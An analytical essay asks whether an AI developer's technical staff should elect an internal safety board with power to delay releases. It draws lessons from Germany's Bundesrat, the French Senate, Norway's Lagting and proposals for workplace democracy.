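# Should an AI developer's technical staff choose its safety board? Lessons from indirectly elected upper chambers

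## How the two upper chambers and a staff-chosen safety board would be selected

An upper chamber is the second house of a parliament. It usually reviews laws that the directly elected lower house has already taken up. In some countries voters choose both houses. In others the upper house is indirectly elected, which means that elected or appointed officeholders choose its members, and ordinary voters only have a say in who those officeholders are. Germany's Bundesrat and the French Senate are two well-known examples, but they work so differently that it is a stretch to call them one model.

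A company that develops advanced AI could borrow the idea by letting its own researchers and engineers elect a safety board with the power to hold back a model. One argument for this is that these staff know the systems better than most outsiders can. The worry is that board members will go easy on the people they oversee if they owe their seats to them. A third view is that the method of appointment matters less than how long members serve, who can remove them and what they can actually block.

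The *selector* is the person or group that chooses the members of an overseeing body. The *supervised body* is the person, group or organisation whose decisions the overseeing body checks. An overseer is *independent* to the extent that it can decide against the supervised body without losing its seat, pay, access to information or future prospects. The most obvious threat to independence arises when the selector and the supervised body are the same people. In the two upper chambers they are different people, with small exceptions.

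### The Bundesrat

Germany is a federation of 16 states, called Länder (singular Land). Under Article 50 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, the Länder take part in federal legislation and administration through the Bundesrat. Under Article 51, the Bundesrat's members come from the Land governments, "which appoint and recall them" (English text from Legislationline, a legal database run by the OSCE's human rights office).

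Elections to the Bundesrat "simply do not exist", according to its website. Voters in each Land elect a parliament, the majority there forms a government, and the government sends some of its ministers to the Bundesrat. An opposition party in a Land gets no seat, however many votes it won. The chamber has no terms, and some of its members change whenever a Land gets a new government.

Each Land has at least three votes in the Bundesrat. Those with more than two million inhabitants have four, those with more than six million have five, and those with more than seven million have six, for a total of 69. A Land must cast its votes as a bloc, and the Bundesrat describes its members as having no "free mandate". According to *La chambre haute allemande* (2026), a study of the Bundesrat by the French Senate's international relations staff, the ministries of each Land agree on a position before the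 Bundesrat's committees meet, and the Land cabinet takes up the politically important items. The minister in the hall then delivers the agreed position. A coalition whose parties cannot agree has to abstain. Because a decision needs 35 of the 69 votes however many Länder abstain, an abstention has the same effect as a no.

Bundesrat members automatically lose their seats when they leave their Land government, which can also recall them. The chamber therefore has very little independence from the governments that select its members. This does little harm to its main job, because those governments are not the ones it checks.

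The Bundesrat mainly checks federal legislation. The Bundestag, the directly elected lower house, adopts each federal bill and passes it to the Bundesrat, and the next step depends on the kind of bill. A *consent bill* fails unless the Bundesrat agrees to it. The Bundesrat's *Consent and objection bills* lists three kinds: constitutional amendments (which need two thirds of the votes, or 46), bills that affect Land finances in particular ways, and some bills that intrude on how the Länder run their own administration. A federalism reform in 2006 cut the share of laws that need consent from 60 percent to about 40 percent, by the Sénat's figures.

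All other bills are *objection bills*. Article 77 gives the Bundesrat three weeks to call for a mediation committee with members from both houses. After mediation, it has two weeks to object. A majority of the Bundestag's members can override an objection that passed by a bare majority, but overriding one backed by two thirds of the Bundesrat's votes takes a two-thirds majority that includes at least half of all Bundestag members. Under Article 78 the bill becomes law if the Bundesrat consents, lets the deadlines pass, withdraws its objection or is overridden.

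Much therefore depends on a bill's class. The Bundestag may split a bill in two so that only one part needs the Bundesrat's consent. The Federal Constitutional Court has allowed this practice, but the Bundesrat would like to limit it. When the houses disagree about a bill's class, the Federal President decides first and the Court makes the final decision.

Outside legislation, the chamber is a weaker check. The Federal Government must keep it informed, and ministers must attend if it asks. But it cannot set up a committee of inquiry or bring the government down.

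Neither the Bundestag nor the Federal Government votes on who sits in the Bundesrat, and the Bundesrat's rules of procedure forbid anyone to belong to both houses. Political parties connect federal and Land politics, and a chancellor may have many allies among the Land premiers, but these ties give the chancellor influence without any power to appoint members.

In one kind of case, the Bundesrat judges the governments that choose its members. The Länder generally carry out federal laws, and under Article 84 the Bundesrat may have to decide whether a Land has broken the law in doing so. The rules of procedure let the accused Land vote, but it has at most six of the 69 votes, and the losing side can challenge the decision in the Federal Constitutional Court. Even so, every member deciding the case is a delegate of a government that could later face the same accusation.

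### The French Senate

French senators are elected, but not by the public. Article 3 of the 1958 constitution, as translated in *Constitution of October 4* from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, allows suffrage to be "direct or indirect". Under Article 24, the Senate is elected indirectly and represents the country's territorial communities, such as its communes, départements and regions.

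The electoral college has about 172,600 members, according to the Sénat's election website (2026). The Local's *How do French Senate elections work* (2023) gives an older figure of 162,000, which dates from the previous election. Mayors and delegates of municipal councils make up 95 percent of the college. The rest are regional and departmental councillors, senators, and deputies (members of the National Assembly).

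Each of France's 34,874 communes has at least one delegate. Councils in communes of fewer than 9,000 inhabitants elect between one and 15 delegates. In communes of 9,000 or more, all municipal councillors vote, and in those above 30,000 the council also elects one delegate from outside the council for every 800 inhabitants above that number. These extra delegates are less directly connected to the public than the rest of the college, because ordinary voters haven't elected them to any office. Electors who miss the vote without a good reason pay a fine of 100 euros, so almost all of them turn up.

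The 348 senators serve six-year terms, and about half the seats come up every three years. The halves are slightly unequal because the law divides them by département. On 27 September 2026, some 93,500 electors filled 178 seats. The public had elected municipal councils in March, and the councils had chosen their delegates to the September vote in June. Jacquot (2026) reported in *Sénatoriales 2026*, for the broadcaster Public Sénat, that the right and centre lost some of their majority and the left held up a little better. The National Rally won enough seats to form a group of at least 14. It had long had few senators because it had few local councillors.

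Small rural communes weigh heavily in the electoral college, which has helped the right hold the Senate since 1958, except between 2011 and 2014. Control of the National Assembly changed hands repeatedly over the same period. Separating the selector from the supervised body does not guarantee that the selector is neutral.

Once elected, French senators are far more secure than their German counterparts. Article 27, in the English extracts titled *France*, rules out binding mandates, so the mayors who elected a senator cannot dictate the senator's votes. They also cannot recall a senator between elections. Article 12 lets the President of the Republic dissolve the National Assembly, but no one can dissolve the Senate.

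The Senate can delay ordinary laws and win concessions from a government in a hurry, but it cannot stop a determined government with a majority in the National Assembly. Both houses debate and amend every bill. If they still disagree after two readings each (one under the accelerated procedure), Article 45 lets the prime minister convene a joint committee with equal numbers from each house. If that fails, the government can order one more reading in both houses and then ask the National Assembly to decide alone.

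The Senate can veto a constitutional amendment, because Article 89 requires both houses to pass the same text before it goes to a referendum or, for a government bill, to a joint session that must approve it by three fifths. It also shares Parliament's duty under Article 24 to monitor the government and assess public policies.

The National Assembly has a small part in selecting the Senate, since its members sit in the electoral college. The legal scholar Esplugas-Labatut calls the presence of deputies and senators there curious. The 577 deputies make up only about a third of one percent of the electors. Their share is higher in a few small colleges, such as the one for French citizens abroad, where 11 of the roughly 540 electors are deputies, or about two percent.

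### Selectors and supervised bodies compared

| Body | Selector | Supervised body | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesrat | The 16 Land governments | The Bundestag and the Federal Government | No shared members and no federal vote on appointments; a Land does vote when the Bundesrat judges that Land's own conduct |
| French Senate | About 172,600 electors, 95 percent of them mayors and municipal delegates | The National Assembly and the government | Deputies are about 0.3 percent of the electors |
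| Staff-chosen safety board (hypothetical) | The developer's technical staff | Management, and in part the staff's own work | Possibly large: management hires the voters, and the voters build the models |

The two chambers are only partly a case of politicians choosing their own overseers. Politicians choose the members, but these politicians belong to another level of government and did not get their offices from the national government or the national lower house. Some other chambers have been filled by the supervised body from its own ranks.

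The law also gives this separation some protection by limiting how far national politicians can change the bodies that choose the upper chambers. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law bars any amendment affecting the division of the country into Länder or their participation in principle in making laws, so the Bundestag could not abolish the Bundesrat's selectors even with the Bundesrat's help. France's safeguard is less absolute. In 2000 Parliament passed a law that would have given large towns more delegates in the electoral college, but the Constitutional Council struck that measure down, ruling that the Senate must represent local authorities.

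### The staff-chosen safety board

In this report, a staff-chosen safety board is a board inside an AI developer, elected by the developer's technical staff, with power to delay or stop a model's training or release. No frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, is known to have one. Members of existing bodies, such as the safety committee of OpenAI's board and the trust that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, are chosen in other ways. The design is therefore hypothetical, and much about how it would work depends on details its supporters would have to fill in.

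Four groups matter in such a company. *Management* is the chief executive and the other executives, who decide what to train and when to release it, and who hire, promote and dismiss people. The *technical staff* are the researchers and engineers who build, test and run the models. The *directors* sit on the company's main board, appoint the chief executive and are legally responsible for overseeing the company. The *owners* hold the shares and, in an ordinary company, elect the directors. One person can belong to several groups. A founder may be an executive, a director and a large owner, and an engineer with stock options has an owner's financial interest in the next release.

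In the simplest version of the design, the technical staff would choose the safety board, which would check management. The owners would have no vote on its members. Depending on the company's rules, the directors could either override the safety board or be bound by it. Described this way, the arrangement resembles the two upper chambers in that one group chooses the members and a different group submits its decisions for review.

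The resemblance weakens at the start of the chain, because both parliamentary chains begin with the public. A French mayor can vote against the government's preferred candidate and stay in office, since the government did not appoint the mayor and cannot easily remove one. The technical staff can vote because management hired them, and they lose their vote if management dismisses them. This still formally counts as indirect election, since the voters were themselves appointed, but the body being supervised appointed them.

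Whether the board would supervise its own voters depends on what it reviews. If it reviews executives' decisions about timing and release, the voters and the people it supervises are at least different. If it reviews whether a model is safe, it also judges the work of the engineers who trained and tested that model, and they voted for the board's members. The same conflict arises in the Bundesrat in the unusual cases where the Länder judge one another, but in the company it could be routine.

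Someone would also have to draw up the electoral roll, deciding whether contractors can vote and whether a research director who manages 50 people counts as technical staff or management. If most of a company's engineers work on making models more capable and only a few on making them safe, one vote per engineer would give the first group control of the board, much as small communes have given the right a lasting advantage in the Senate. Reserving seats for safety researchers would change that, as would allowing only outsiders to stand as candidates.

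Who elects the board and how freely its members can vote are separate choices. Under the German model, each research division would send a delegate who votes as instructed and whom the division can recall. Under the French model, members would serve fixed terms and take no instructions. Staff would choose the board in both cases, but the two boards would behave very differently in the week before a big launch.

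The power to "delay or stop" a release could take two forms. A board whose approval is required would be in roughly the Bundesrat's position on a consent bill, while one that can only delay a release until the directors overrule it would be closer to the Senate on an ordinary law. The German override rule suggests a middle course, in which a veto by two thirds of the safety board would take two thirds of the directors to overturn. Whatever the threshold, someone outside management would need to decide which releases the veto covers, because otherwise the developer could avoid it by splitting a model release into updates too small to require a vote, much as the Bundestag can split a bill so that part of it doesn't need the Bundesrat's consent.

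## The case for letting technical staff choose the board

The argument for letting officeholders choose other officeholders is older than either of these chambers. In February 1788, during the fight over ratifying the US constitution, *Federalist 62* defended the plan for state legislatures to choose the members of the federal Senate. James Madison, its likely author, saw a "double advantage" in the plan. It would favour "a select appointment", which presumably meant a careful choice by a small group of well-informed people. It would also give the state governments a part in forming the federal government, and so help to secure their own authority. (Voters have elected US senators directly since 1913.)

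Both advantages have a counterpart inside an AI developer. An engineer who has worked beside a candidate for three years knows, unlike a shareholder who has only read a CV, whether that person understands test results and whether they tend to give way when a launch date is close. Electing the board would also give the people who build the models some influence over decisions that executives now make without them. But Madison was writing about a chamber that did not yet exist, and the records of the French and German chambers can be used to check his prediction.

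### Two indirectly elected chambers in practice

On 1 May 2018 Alexandre Benalla, a security aide to President Emmanuel Macron of France, beat a protester while wearing a riot helmet and police tags. The press revealed this in July, and on 23 July the Senate gave its law committee the powers of a committee of inquiry. The Sénat's *Affaire Benalla* (2019) reports that over the next six months the committee heard 48 people in 34 public hearings and obtained more than 500 pages of documents. The committee had to remind the authorities three times to get some answers. Benalla agreed to testify only after learning that he could go to prison for refusing, according to Lough's *Team Macron challenges French Senate over bodyguard hearing* (Reuters). Macron's allies meanwhile warned the senators against abusing their power.

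The committee concluded that Benalla had very probably played an essential part in the president's security, despite witnesses' stubborn denials at the hearings, and that his interference had seriously weakened that security. The inquiry's full report, *Rapport d'information* (Jourda and Sueur, 2019), made 13 proposals and rejected the complaint that the inquiry had breached the separation of powers. The Senate then asked prosecutors to investigate the testimony of three of Macron's top aides, including his chief of staff (*French Senate urges probe of Macron aides over bodyguard scandal*). The public-law scholar Benjamin Morel, interviewed in Revue Politique et Parlementaire's *Affaire Benalla*, saw no breach in that request either.

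The Senate could do this because Macron did not control it. His party, founded in 2016, won the National Assembly in 2017, but most of the local councillors in the Senate's electoral college had won their seats in 2014. Supporters of indirect election hope for this outcome, in which a leader who sweeps one election does not automatically fill the body that investigates the government. But the conservatives who ran the Senate also had party reasons to embarrass Macron, and the Senate could only expose the affair and refer it to prosecutors.

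The Bundesrat's power is easier to measure, by the share of new federal laws that need its consent. According to the Bundestag's *Statistik zur Gesetzgebung* (2026), that share was 50.6 percent in the parliament of 2002 to 2005 (195 of 385 laws), 41.8 percent in the next parliament, and 34.7 percent in the parliament of 2021 to 2025 (114 of 329). The federalism reform came into force on 1 September 2006, about a year into the second of these parliaments. The Sénat reports a drop from 60 percent, but that figure fits the mid-1990s better than the years just before the reform, so part of the decline must have causes other than the reform. In *Der Politikverflechtungsfalle entwischt?*, Zohlnhöfer studied the first 28 months after the reform and found that the laws freed from the consent requirement seemed to be mainly routine ones.

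The Bundesrat rarely defeats a bill outright. Between 1990 and 2025, only 40 bills failed because it refused consent, while 4,555 laws were enacted. Bargaining is much more common, at least when different parties control the two houses. From 2002 to 2005, when Länder run by the federal opposition held most of the Bundesrat's votes, 100 bills went to mediation, a quarter of all those the Bundestag passed, and 88 of them became law. A companion set of tables from the Bundestag (2026) shows that the Bundesrat refused consent 21 times in the same years. Fifteen of the laws concerned took effect later and five never did. The Bundesrat also raised 22 objections to bills that did not need its consent, and the Bundestag overrode all of them. In the following parliament, when the two largest parties governed together, the Bundesrat refused consent once.

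An indirectly elected chamber can investigate a president's office and make a government bargain over its bills. If a safety board worked the same way, its veto would more often lead to another month of testing than to a cancelled model. But in both countries the chamber was toughest when a rival party held it, and an AI developer has no opposition party, so the board would need another motive to say no. Supporters expect that motive to come from the engineers' knowledge and their sense of responsibility for what they build.

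### Ferreras's two-chamber firm

The most developed plan for giving companies a second chamber is *economic bicameralism*, proposed by Isabelle Ferreras, a Belgian sociologist at the University of Louvain. She argues that a firm needs two kinds of investor. Shareholders put in capital, and workers put in their labour, their time and sometimes their health. The firm's decisions govern the workers' daily lives, yet only the shareholders vote on who runs it. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), Ferreras compares this to a Britain ruled by the House of Lords without a House of Commons.

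Her remedy is to add a second chamber, elected by the workers, alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would jointly choose the firm's top management, and its main strategic decisions would need a majority in each, so either chamber could block the other. This goes beyond German *codetermination*, the legal right of employees to elect some members of a company's board. In large German companies, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but the shareholders' side picks the chair, who breaks ties.

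A staff-chosen safety board looks fragile partly because management hires and fires the voters. Ferreras's plan would also make executives depend on workers, since they would need the support of the workers' chamber to get their own jobs. A staff-elected safety board in an otherwise ordinary company would have no such power over the chief executive.

The plan rests on an analogy between the firm and the state, which Ferreras and the political theorist Hélène Landemore have defended together. Both firms and states make rules that people have to obey, and in both, people persistently disagree about what their common effort is for. If people should have a say in the government they live under, they should also have a say in the management they work under. At an Oxford workshop, summarised in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI-Enabled Democracy and Corporate Democratization*, Ferreras sketched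 how a two-chamber firm would work, using the case of Sam Altman, the OpenAI chief executive whom the board dismissed in 2023 and then reinstated.

Ferreras's analogy with Britain compares shareholders to the Lords and workers to the Commons. The new chamber is therefore the popular one, and its voters elect it directly, so the analogy does not support indirect election. A supporter of the safety board can still take from Ferreras the veto and the idea that the people inside a firm are entitled to more than an advisory role.

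Ferreras then argues that AI developers need this arrangement more than most firms do. Regulators could make cars safer by requiring seat belts because they knew what a car was and what people did with it. AI's capabilities and uses keep changing, and insiders find out about them long before any regulator. Rules written from outside are likely to stifle useful work, or to arrive late and in a form the companies can accept. She would rather put the check where developers make and remake the decisions. She also thinks that protecting whistleblowers is too weak a substitute for a workers' chamber that could refuse its consent. Whistleblowers can only raise the alarm, and a company can offset their protection with generous departure packages and non-disclosure agreements.

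This is a good argument that people inside the company have the relevant knowledge, but a weaker one that workers would use it cautiously. Ferreras trusts their "ethical intuitions", and a later section covers the evidence on whether AI staff have acted on such intuitions.

### What reformers have asked for

Ferreras also chaired a committee of 13 scholars that the Spanish government set up to work out how to fulfil the constitution's promise that workers should have a voice in their firms and access to ownership. The committee reported in February 2026. Ferreras and a fellow member, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, discussed its work in the Institute for Ethics in AI's podcast *Reimagining the future of work* (2026).

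*Towards a Right to Shape AI*, the booklet for that conference by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, makes proposals for firms in general. Workers would elect a third of the board in firms with 50 to 1,000 employees and half of it in larger ones. *Works councils*, the elected bodies that represent employees in dealings with management, could veto AI systems that affect hiring, monitoring or the content of work, and the company would pay for an AI expert to advise them. A bank's works council, for example, could block software that grades employees' performance. At an AI developer, staff would have a say over releasing a model to the public only through the board members they elect.

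Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist early in Donald Trump's second term, argues that researchers at AI developers could use their bargaining power to get a representative onto the main board, or formal councils to advise the executives. Very few people can build models more capable than today's best, standout researchers earn $5 million or more a year, and losing them could be fatal to a company. The essay also says that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, because company leaders control the enormous budgets that training needs.

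The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could give worker-run committees more say over decisions usually left to management. It also cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotech company that went public in 2021 with a class of employee shares that carry ten times the votes of common stock. Employees there will probably gain majority control over the board over time.

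| Proposal | Who votes | What they choose | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreras | All the firm's workers | A second chamber beside the shareholders' board | Joint choice of top management and a veto on main strategic decisions |
| International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work | The whole workforce, in time including outsourced workers | A third or half of the main board, plus works councils | Directors' ordinary votes, and a works-council veto on AI used at work |
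| Brookings | Staff at AI developers | A representative on the main board, plus advisory councils | One director's vote, and advice |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Workers from engineers to support staff | Worker-run committees | A say in some management decisions |
| Staff-chosen safety board | Technical staff only | A separate board | Delaying or stopping training or release |

A staff seat on the main board and a separate safety board would do different jobs. A director elected by the staff votes on everything the board decides, including the budget and whether to dismiss the chief executive. Safety is one of many items on the agenda, and a single director among nine can raise concerns but be outvoted. A safety board has a much narrower remit and no vote on who runs the company, but within that remit a majority of its members can hold up a launch that every director wants. A company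 could have both, and could connect them by letting the safety board appoint one of the directors.

None of the four proposals limits the vote to technical staff, and the Collective Intelligence Project calls for including as broad an array of workers as possible. If people deserve a vote because the firm governs them, the office cleaner deserves one as much as the head of model training. Supporters of an electorate of only researchers and engineers therefore have to justify it by what those people know.

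### What insiders know

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) describe the trade-off between inside knowledge and independence. They define an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation. Its tasks could include reviewing model releases. An external board is a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company. An internal board is made up of employees, and the company controls its structure and membership.

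The internal board's great advantage is information, because its members already have a network in the organisation and understand how it works. An external board has to rely on public sources and on what the company decides to share. Schuett and colleagues note that the company can withhold material, exaggerate the reassuring parts, send documents late, or bury the important page in a very long file. They suggest that a board should gather some information itself, for example through a few trusted employees.

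A staff-elected board would start with many contacts among employees. Suppose an engineer finds a serious flaw in a model, and the research lead, who wants to release it anyway, threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. Schuett and colleagues use this example to argue that an ethics board could be a contact point for whistleblowers, provided that employees trust it. The engineer has some reason to trust a board member chosen by colleagues, and perhaps more than if the chief executive had made the choice.

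Staff opposition can also force a company to close a board. In 2019 Google announced an external AI council that included members many employees found unacceptable, and shut it down a week later after internal petitions. An election would at least have warned the company of the opposition. Yet Schuett and colleagues, in their discussion of how to appoint members, consider appointment by the directors, a special formation committee or the existing board, but not a vote by employees.

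German workplaces offer some practical support for the information argument. Adams-Prassl says that companies often do better when they adapt standard software with the works council's help than when they hire consultants who do not know the business. Employees are then more likely to accept the software, and the company may avoid switching on intrusive features that it never wanted. But workers and managers both gain when ordinary business software fits better, so a dispute over whether to postpone a profitable model would be a harder test.

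The weaknesses that Schuett and colleagues find in internal boards are serious for this design. Senior management or the directors can disband an internal board at any time. Its members will find it hard to oppose the company openly, particularly when safety conflicts with profit, and they have little protection if the company retaliates. Making the board's decisions legally binding is also very difficult, perhaps impossible. Electing the members solves none of these problems. It might make abolishing the board more embarrassing, but a company in a hurry can do it anyway.

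A stronger version of the design would have the technical staff elect outsiders to an external board whose contract with the company makes its decisions binding. The staff could still use their knowledge to judge candidates, and the members would still have people inside to call, though they would be somewhat less familiar with the company's day-to-day work. Legally, a company that ignored the board would at worst be liable for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to accept a board with this much power.

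### Employees who can leave and outsiders who cannot vote

Critics of the analogy between firm and state point out that an employee can resign much more easily than a citizen can emigrate. On this view, people who stay in a job have accepted its authority and have no claim to elect anyone. The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work replies, in effect, that investors are the ones who can really leave. They can move their money, while workers are "anchored" in places and communities and bear large risks without matching rights.

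That answer is reasonable for a warehouse worker in a town with one big employer, but poor for a star AI researcher whom several rival companies would like to hire. But the objection applies to the claim that staff deserve a vote for their own protection, and a safety board exists mainly to protect other people. When a worried engineer resigns, the company still has the risky model and one fewer person who understands what is wrong with it. The Brookings essay acknowledges that others replace those who quit, often with similar ideas. Easy exit may even make the staff vote work better, because a voter who could find another job within a week has less reason to fear management.

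The other objection is harder to answer. If an AI system causes a disaster, most of the victims will never have worked for the developer, so they would have had no vote on its safety board. The principle behind Ferreras's plan makes this problem worse. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work*, which she co-wrote, objects that a few investors and corporate leaders govern people's lives as citizens and consumers as well as workers. If being governed entitles people to a vote, citizens and consumers should have one too, and employees would be only a small part of the electorate.

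One reply is that the public has no vote now either, and the Collective Intelligence Project argues that employees represent broader interests and values than executives and major shareholders do. That makes a staff vote a limited improvement. But the Project also warns that employees cannot necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest when a small elite among them stands to make a great deal of money, and frontier AI developers fit that description fairly well.

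Supporters could also widen the electorate. The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work wants companies to identify the outsourced workers who label data and moderate content, many of them in poorer countries, with the aim of representing them too. These workers see things that researchers at headquarters may miss. The committee also says that people who produce user data for the AI industry should count as labour investors. Taken literally, that could cover almost anyone who uses the internet, and there is no obvious way to run a vote that large.

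The Collective Intelligence Project makes a more workable suggestion, a council of experts and members of the public with rotating membership and perhaps a seat on the company's main board. A developer could similarly reserve seats on the safety board. Two or three members of the public would do more to meet the objection than giving the vote to another thousand employees, although the staff would no longer choose the whole board.

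## The case against letting a supervised body choose its overseer

Opponents of a staff-chosen safety board rely on a rule that Madison set out in *Federalist 51*, three weeks before *Federalist 62* praised the choice of senators by state legislatures. He argued that each branch of government should have "a will of its own", and that the members of each should therefore have "as little agency as possible" in appointing the members of the others. Under a strict version of this rule, the people would choose legislators, the executive and judges through entirely separate channels.

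Madison thought each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, but he did not expect strict adherence and made an exception for judges. Judges need unusual qualifications, he argued, so they should be chosen by whatever method best finds qualified people. They also hold office permanently, which soon destroys any sense that they depend on whoever appointed them. He added that if one branch controls another's pay, the second branch's independence in everything else is "merely nominal".

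Madison's rule counts against letting people help choose those who will supervise them, which would often happen if staff chose the safety board. None of this counts against indirect election itself, since the House of Representatives, which the Senate was supposed to check, would have no vote on the senators.

### The Virginia Plan and the Norwegian Lagting

The framers of the US constitution nearly adopted a Senate with this defect. On 29 May 1787 Edmund Randolph of Virginia presented the Virginia Plan, an outline for a new national government, to the convention in Philadelphia. Randolph blamed the country's troubles on the "turbulence and follies of democracy" and hoped that a good senate would restrain them. But under his plan the people would elect the lower house, and the lower house would then choose the senators who were meant to restrain it, from candidates the state legislatures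 nominated.

According to Madison's notes, reproduced in Teaching American History's *CC Day 6*, James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected on 31 May to both nomination by the state legislatures and election by the lower house, because he thought the upper house should be independent of both. He wanted the people to elect both houses. The delegates rejected the plan's method by seven states to three, with Madison's own delegation, Virginia, voting in favour.

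On 7 June the convention voted to let the state legislatures choose the upper house, and on 25 June it confirmed this by nine states to two, as the journal in the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention* shows. On 6 June it had rejected, by eight states to three, a proposal to let the state legislatures choose the lower house too (*Debating the Virginia Plan (June 6-7)* covers that debate). If both measures had passed, the state legislatures would have chosen both houses.

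The vote of 31 May reflected more than Wilson's principle. Pierce Butler of South Carolina complained that the plan took too much power from the states, and Richard Spaight of North Carolina wanted the state legislatures to choose the members. Some delegates may have cared more about who gained the seats than about whether the people in them would be independent. But Madison's notes don't record anyone explaining why the lower house would choose its own overseers well.

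Norway used a similar arrangement for almost 200 years. Voters elected a single parliament, the Storting. Its members then picked a quarter of themselves to form an upper division, the Lagting, and the rest formed the lower division, the Odelsting. Smith's *The quasi-bicameral system of Norway* describes how the assembly that wrote the 1814 constitution approved this arrangement by 54 votes to 52. Norway had no federal states for an upper house to represent and was about to abolish its small nobility, so the drafters had no obvious outside group to choose the upper division.

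The Odelsting passed each bill first, and the Lagting could accept or reject it but not rewrite it. If the two still disagreed after a second round, the whole Storting decided by a two-thirds majority. An earlier draft gave Lagting members six-year terms and other members two-year terms. The final version gave everyone three-year terms, so both divisions were always up for election at the same time.

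At first the Storting chose Lagting members for their expertise. In 1814 and 1824 about 65 percent of the Lagting's members had legal training, against 15 percent in the Odelsting. This is some evidence that people choose well among colleagues they know. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half of the century.

In 1884 Norway's liberal opposition prosecuted the king's ministers before a court whose judges it had mostly chosen. The liberals had won 83 of the Storting's 114 seats two years earlier and filled the Lagting with their own supporters. In impeachment cases the Odelsting brought the charges, and the members of the Lagting sat as judges alongside a smaller number from the supreme court. The ministers were charged with not protesting against a royal veto, and the court removed them from office. Their removal helped Norway towards parliamentary government.

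Political parties later divided the Lagting's seats in proportion to their strength in the Storting. This ended the packing, but it also made the Lagting a small copy of the body it was supposed to check. Because of party discipline, open disagreement between the two divisions almost vanished. In the Lagting's last decades, meetings generally took a few minutes. The president noted that nobody wished to speak or vote against the bill and closed the sitting. With very few exceptions, this happened even when the Odelsting had just split sharply over the same bill.

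In 2007 the Storting voted to abolish the division, with one member against, and the change took effect after the 2009 election. According to the Norwegian entry in the Venice Commission's *Report on Bicameralism*, the parliamentary committee thought that Norway could ensure the quality of its laws by other means. It also objected that Lagting members could not present their committees' bills in the Odelsting, even though members of both divisions served on the same committees. At the same time, a reform of the impeachment court removed the Lagting's last separate job.

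Smith concludes that the way the Storting chose the Lagting led inevitably to the Lagting's decline as an independent actor. That may put too much weight on selection. The same voters had elected all the Storting's members on the same day, from the same parties, so they would probably have agreed on most things however the Storting had divided them. Still, a safety board of engineers whose colleagues elect them, and who return to the same teams after each meeting, would have much in common with the Lagting.

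### Four channels of influence

A selector can affect an overseer's decisions in at least four ways, and they call for different remedies.

*Screening* happens before anyone takes a seat. The selector leaves out candidates likely to cause trouble and appoints people who sincerely hold more convenient views, so nobody needs to pressure them afterwards.

*Hope of reappointment* gives members a reason to please whoever will decide whether they get another term, especially towards the end of the current one. The prospect of a promotion or a consulting contract after the term can have the same effect, and an AI developer's management could offer either without having a vote on the board's membership.

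The *threat of removal* affects members while they serve, as in the Bundesrat. Members of a safety board would face the same threat if their voters could recall them during a dispute over a launch, although the voters might equally recall a member for being too lenient.

*Shared outlook* can weaken oversight without any pressure or calculation. If the selector and the overseer have the same training, work on the same problems and hear the same arguments, they are likely to find the same risks acceptable. Members of the twentieth-century Lagting, for example, had little reason to fear the Odelsting, but they came from the same parties as its members and had sat through the same committee meetings.

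A long term that nobody can renew or cut short prevents most of the influence exerted through reappointment and removal. It does nothing about screening, which happens before the term begins, and little about a shared outlook. Those two are also harder for outsiders to detect, because journalists can report a dismissal but can't easily tell an agreeable board from any other.

### How much screening can do

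A selector who screens candidates can leave many critics in the pool and still get a compliant board. The following example uses invented numbers.

A company needs to choose a five-person safety board from 20 qualified people. Ten of them would vote to block a particular risky release, and ten would allow it. Blocking takes three votes. If the company picks the members at random, the board has a blocking majority half the time, since the two groups are the same size.

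Now suppose the selector may strike five names before the draw, and strikes five of the ten blockers. Fifteen candidates remain, and five of them would block the release. Of the 3,003 possible five-person boards, 450 contain exactly three blockers, 50 contain four and one contains all five. So 501 boards would block the release, and the chance of a block has fallen from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

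| Blockers struck out | Candidates left | Blockers left | Chance that the board blocks the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 17 | 7 | 31% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 17% |
| 7 | 13 | 3 | 3.5% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 0% |

With five strikes, a third of the remaining candidates would still block the release. The company could truthfully tell the public that it had left many critics in the pool and drawn the board by lot, and every member would vote with a clear conscience.

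The calculation assumes that the selector knows who the blockers are. Striking out five names at random would leave the chance at 50 percent. Supporters of a staff vote rely on engineers' knowledge of their colleagues, which would help a voter who wants a quiet board as much as one who wants a tough board.

The example also assumes that the selector wants the release to go ahead. Worried staff could instead strike out five of the ten people who would allow it, which would raise the chance of a block to about 83 percent. So the example shows that a selector with modest control can pass its own preferences on to the board, whatever they are. It doesn't show that staff selection produces lenient boards, because that depends a good deal on what an AI developer's technical staff want.

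Nobody would formally strike out names in a real staff election, but management could get a similar result earlier by deciding whom to hire, who is senior enough to stand or who can be spared from other work to serve. The Virginia Plan partly guarded against this kind of control by letting the lower house choose only from the state legislatures' nominees. But if there were more nominees than seats, the lower house could have passed over the ones it feared.

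### Appointment from outside

People who accept this argument generally want someone outside the company to choose the overseers. One of the most far-reaching proposals is in *First, Do No Harm*, a plan from Abdul El-Sayed's 2026 campaign for the US Senate in Michigan. At every frontier developer, directors elected by the public or appointed by public authorities would hold half the board's seats plus one, so shareholders would lose their majority. These directors could not go back to work for a major technology company afterwards, which would remove the most obvious reward for cooperating with the company they oversaw.

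The plan does not settle who would make the public appointments. A director appointed by the president would have different loyalties from an elected one, and the argument from *Federalist 51* applies to both. The plan also calls for an independent agency, like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to evaluate frontier models before deployment. Drug companies run or pay for most trials of their products, although the plan justifies the agency by claiming that they are not allowed to test their own drugs. The FDA reviews the results and can refuse approval, so the comparison supports an outside decision better than it supports outside testing.

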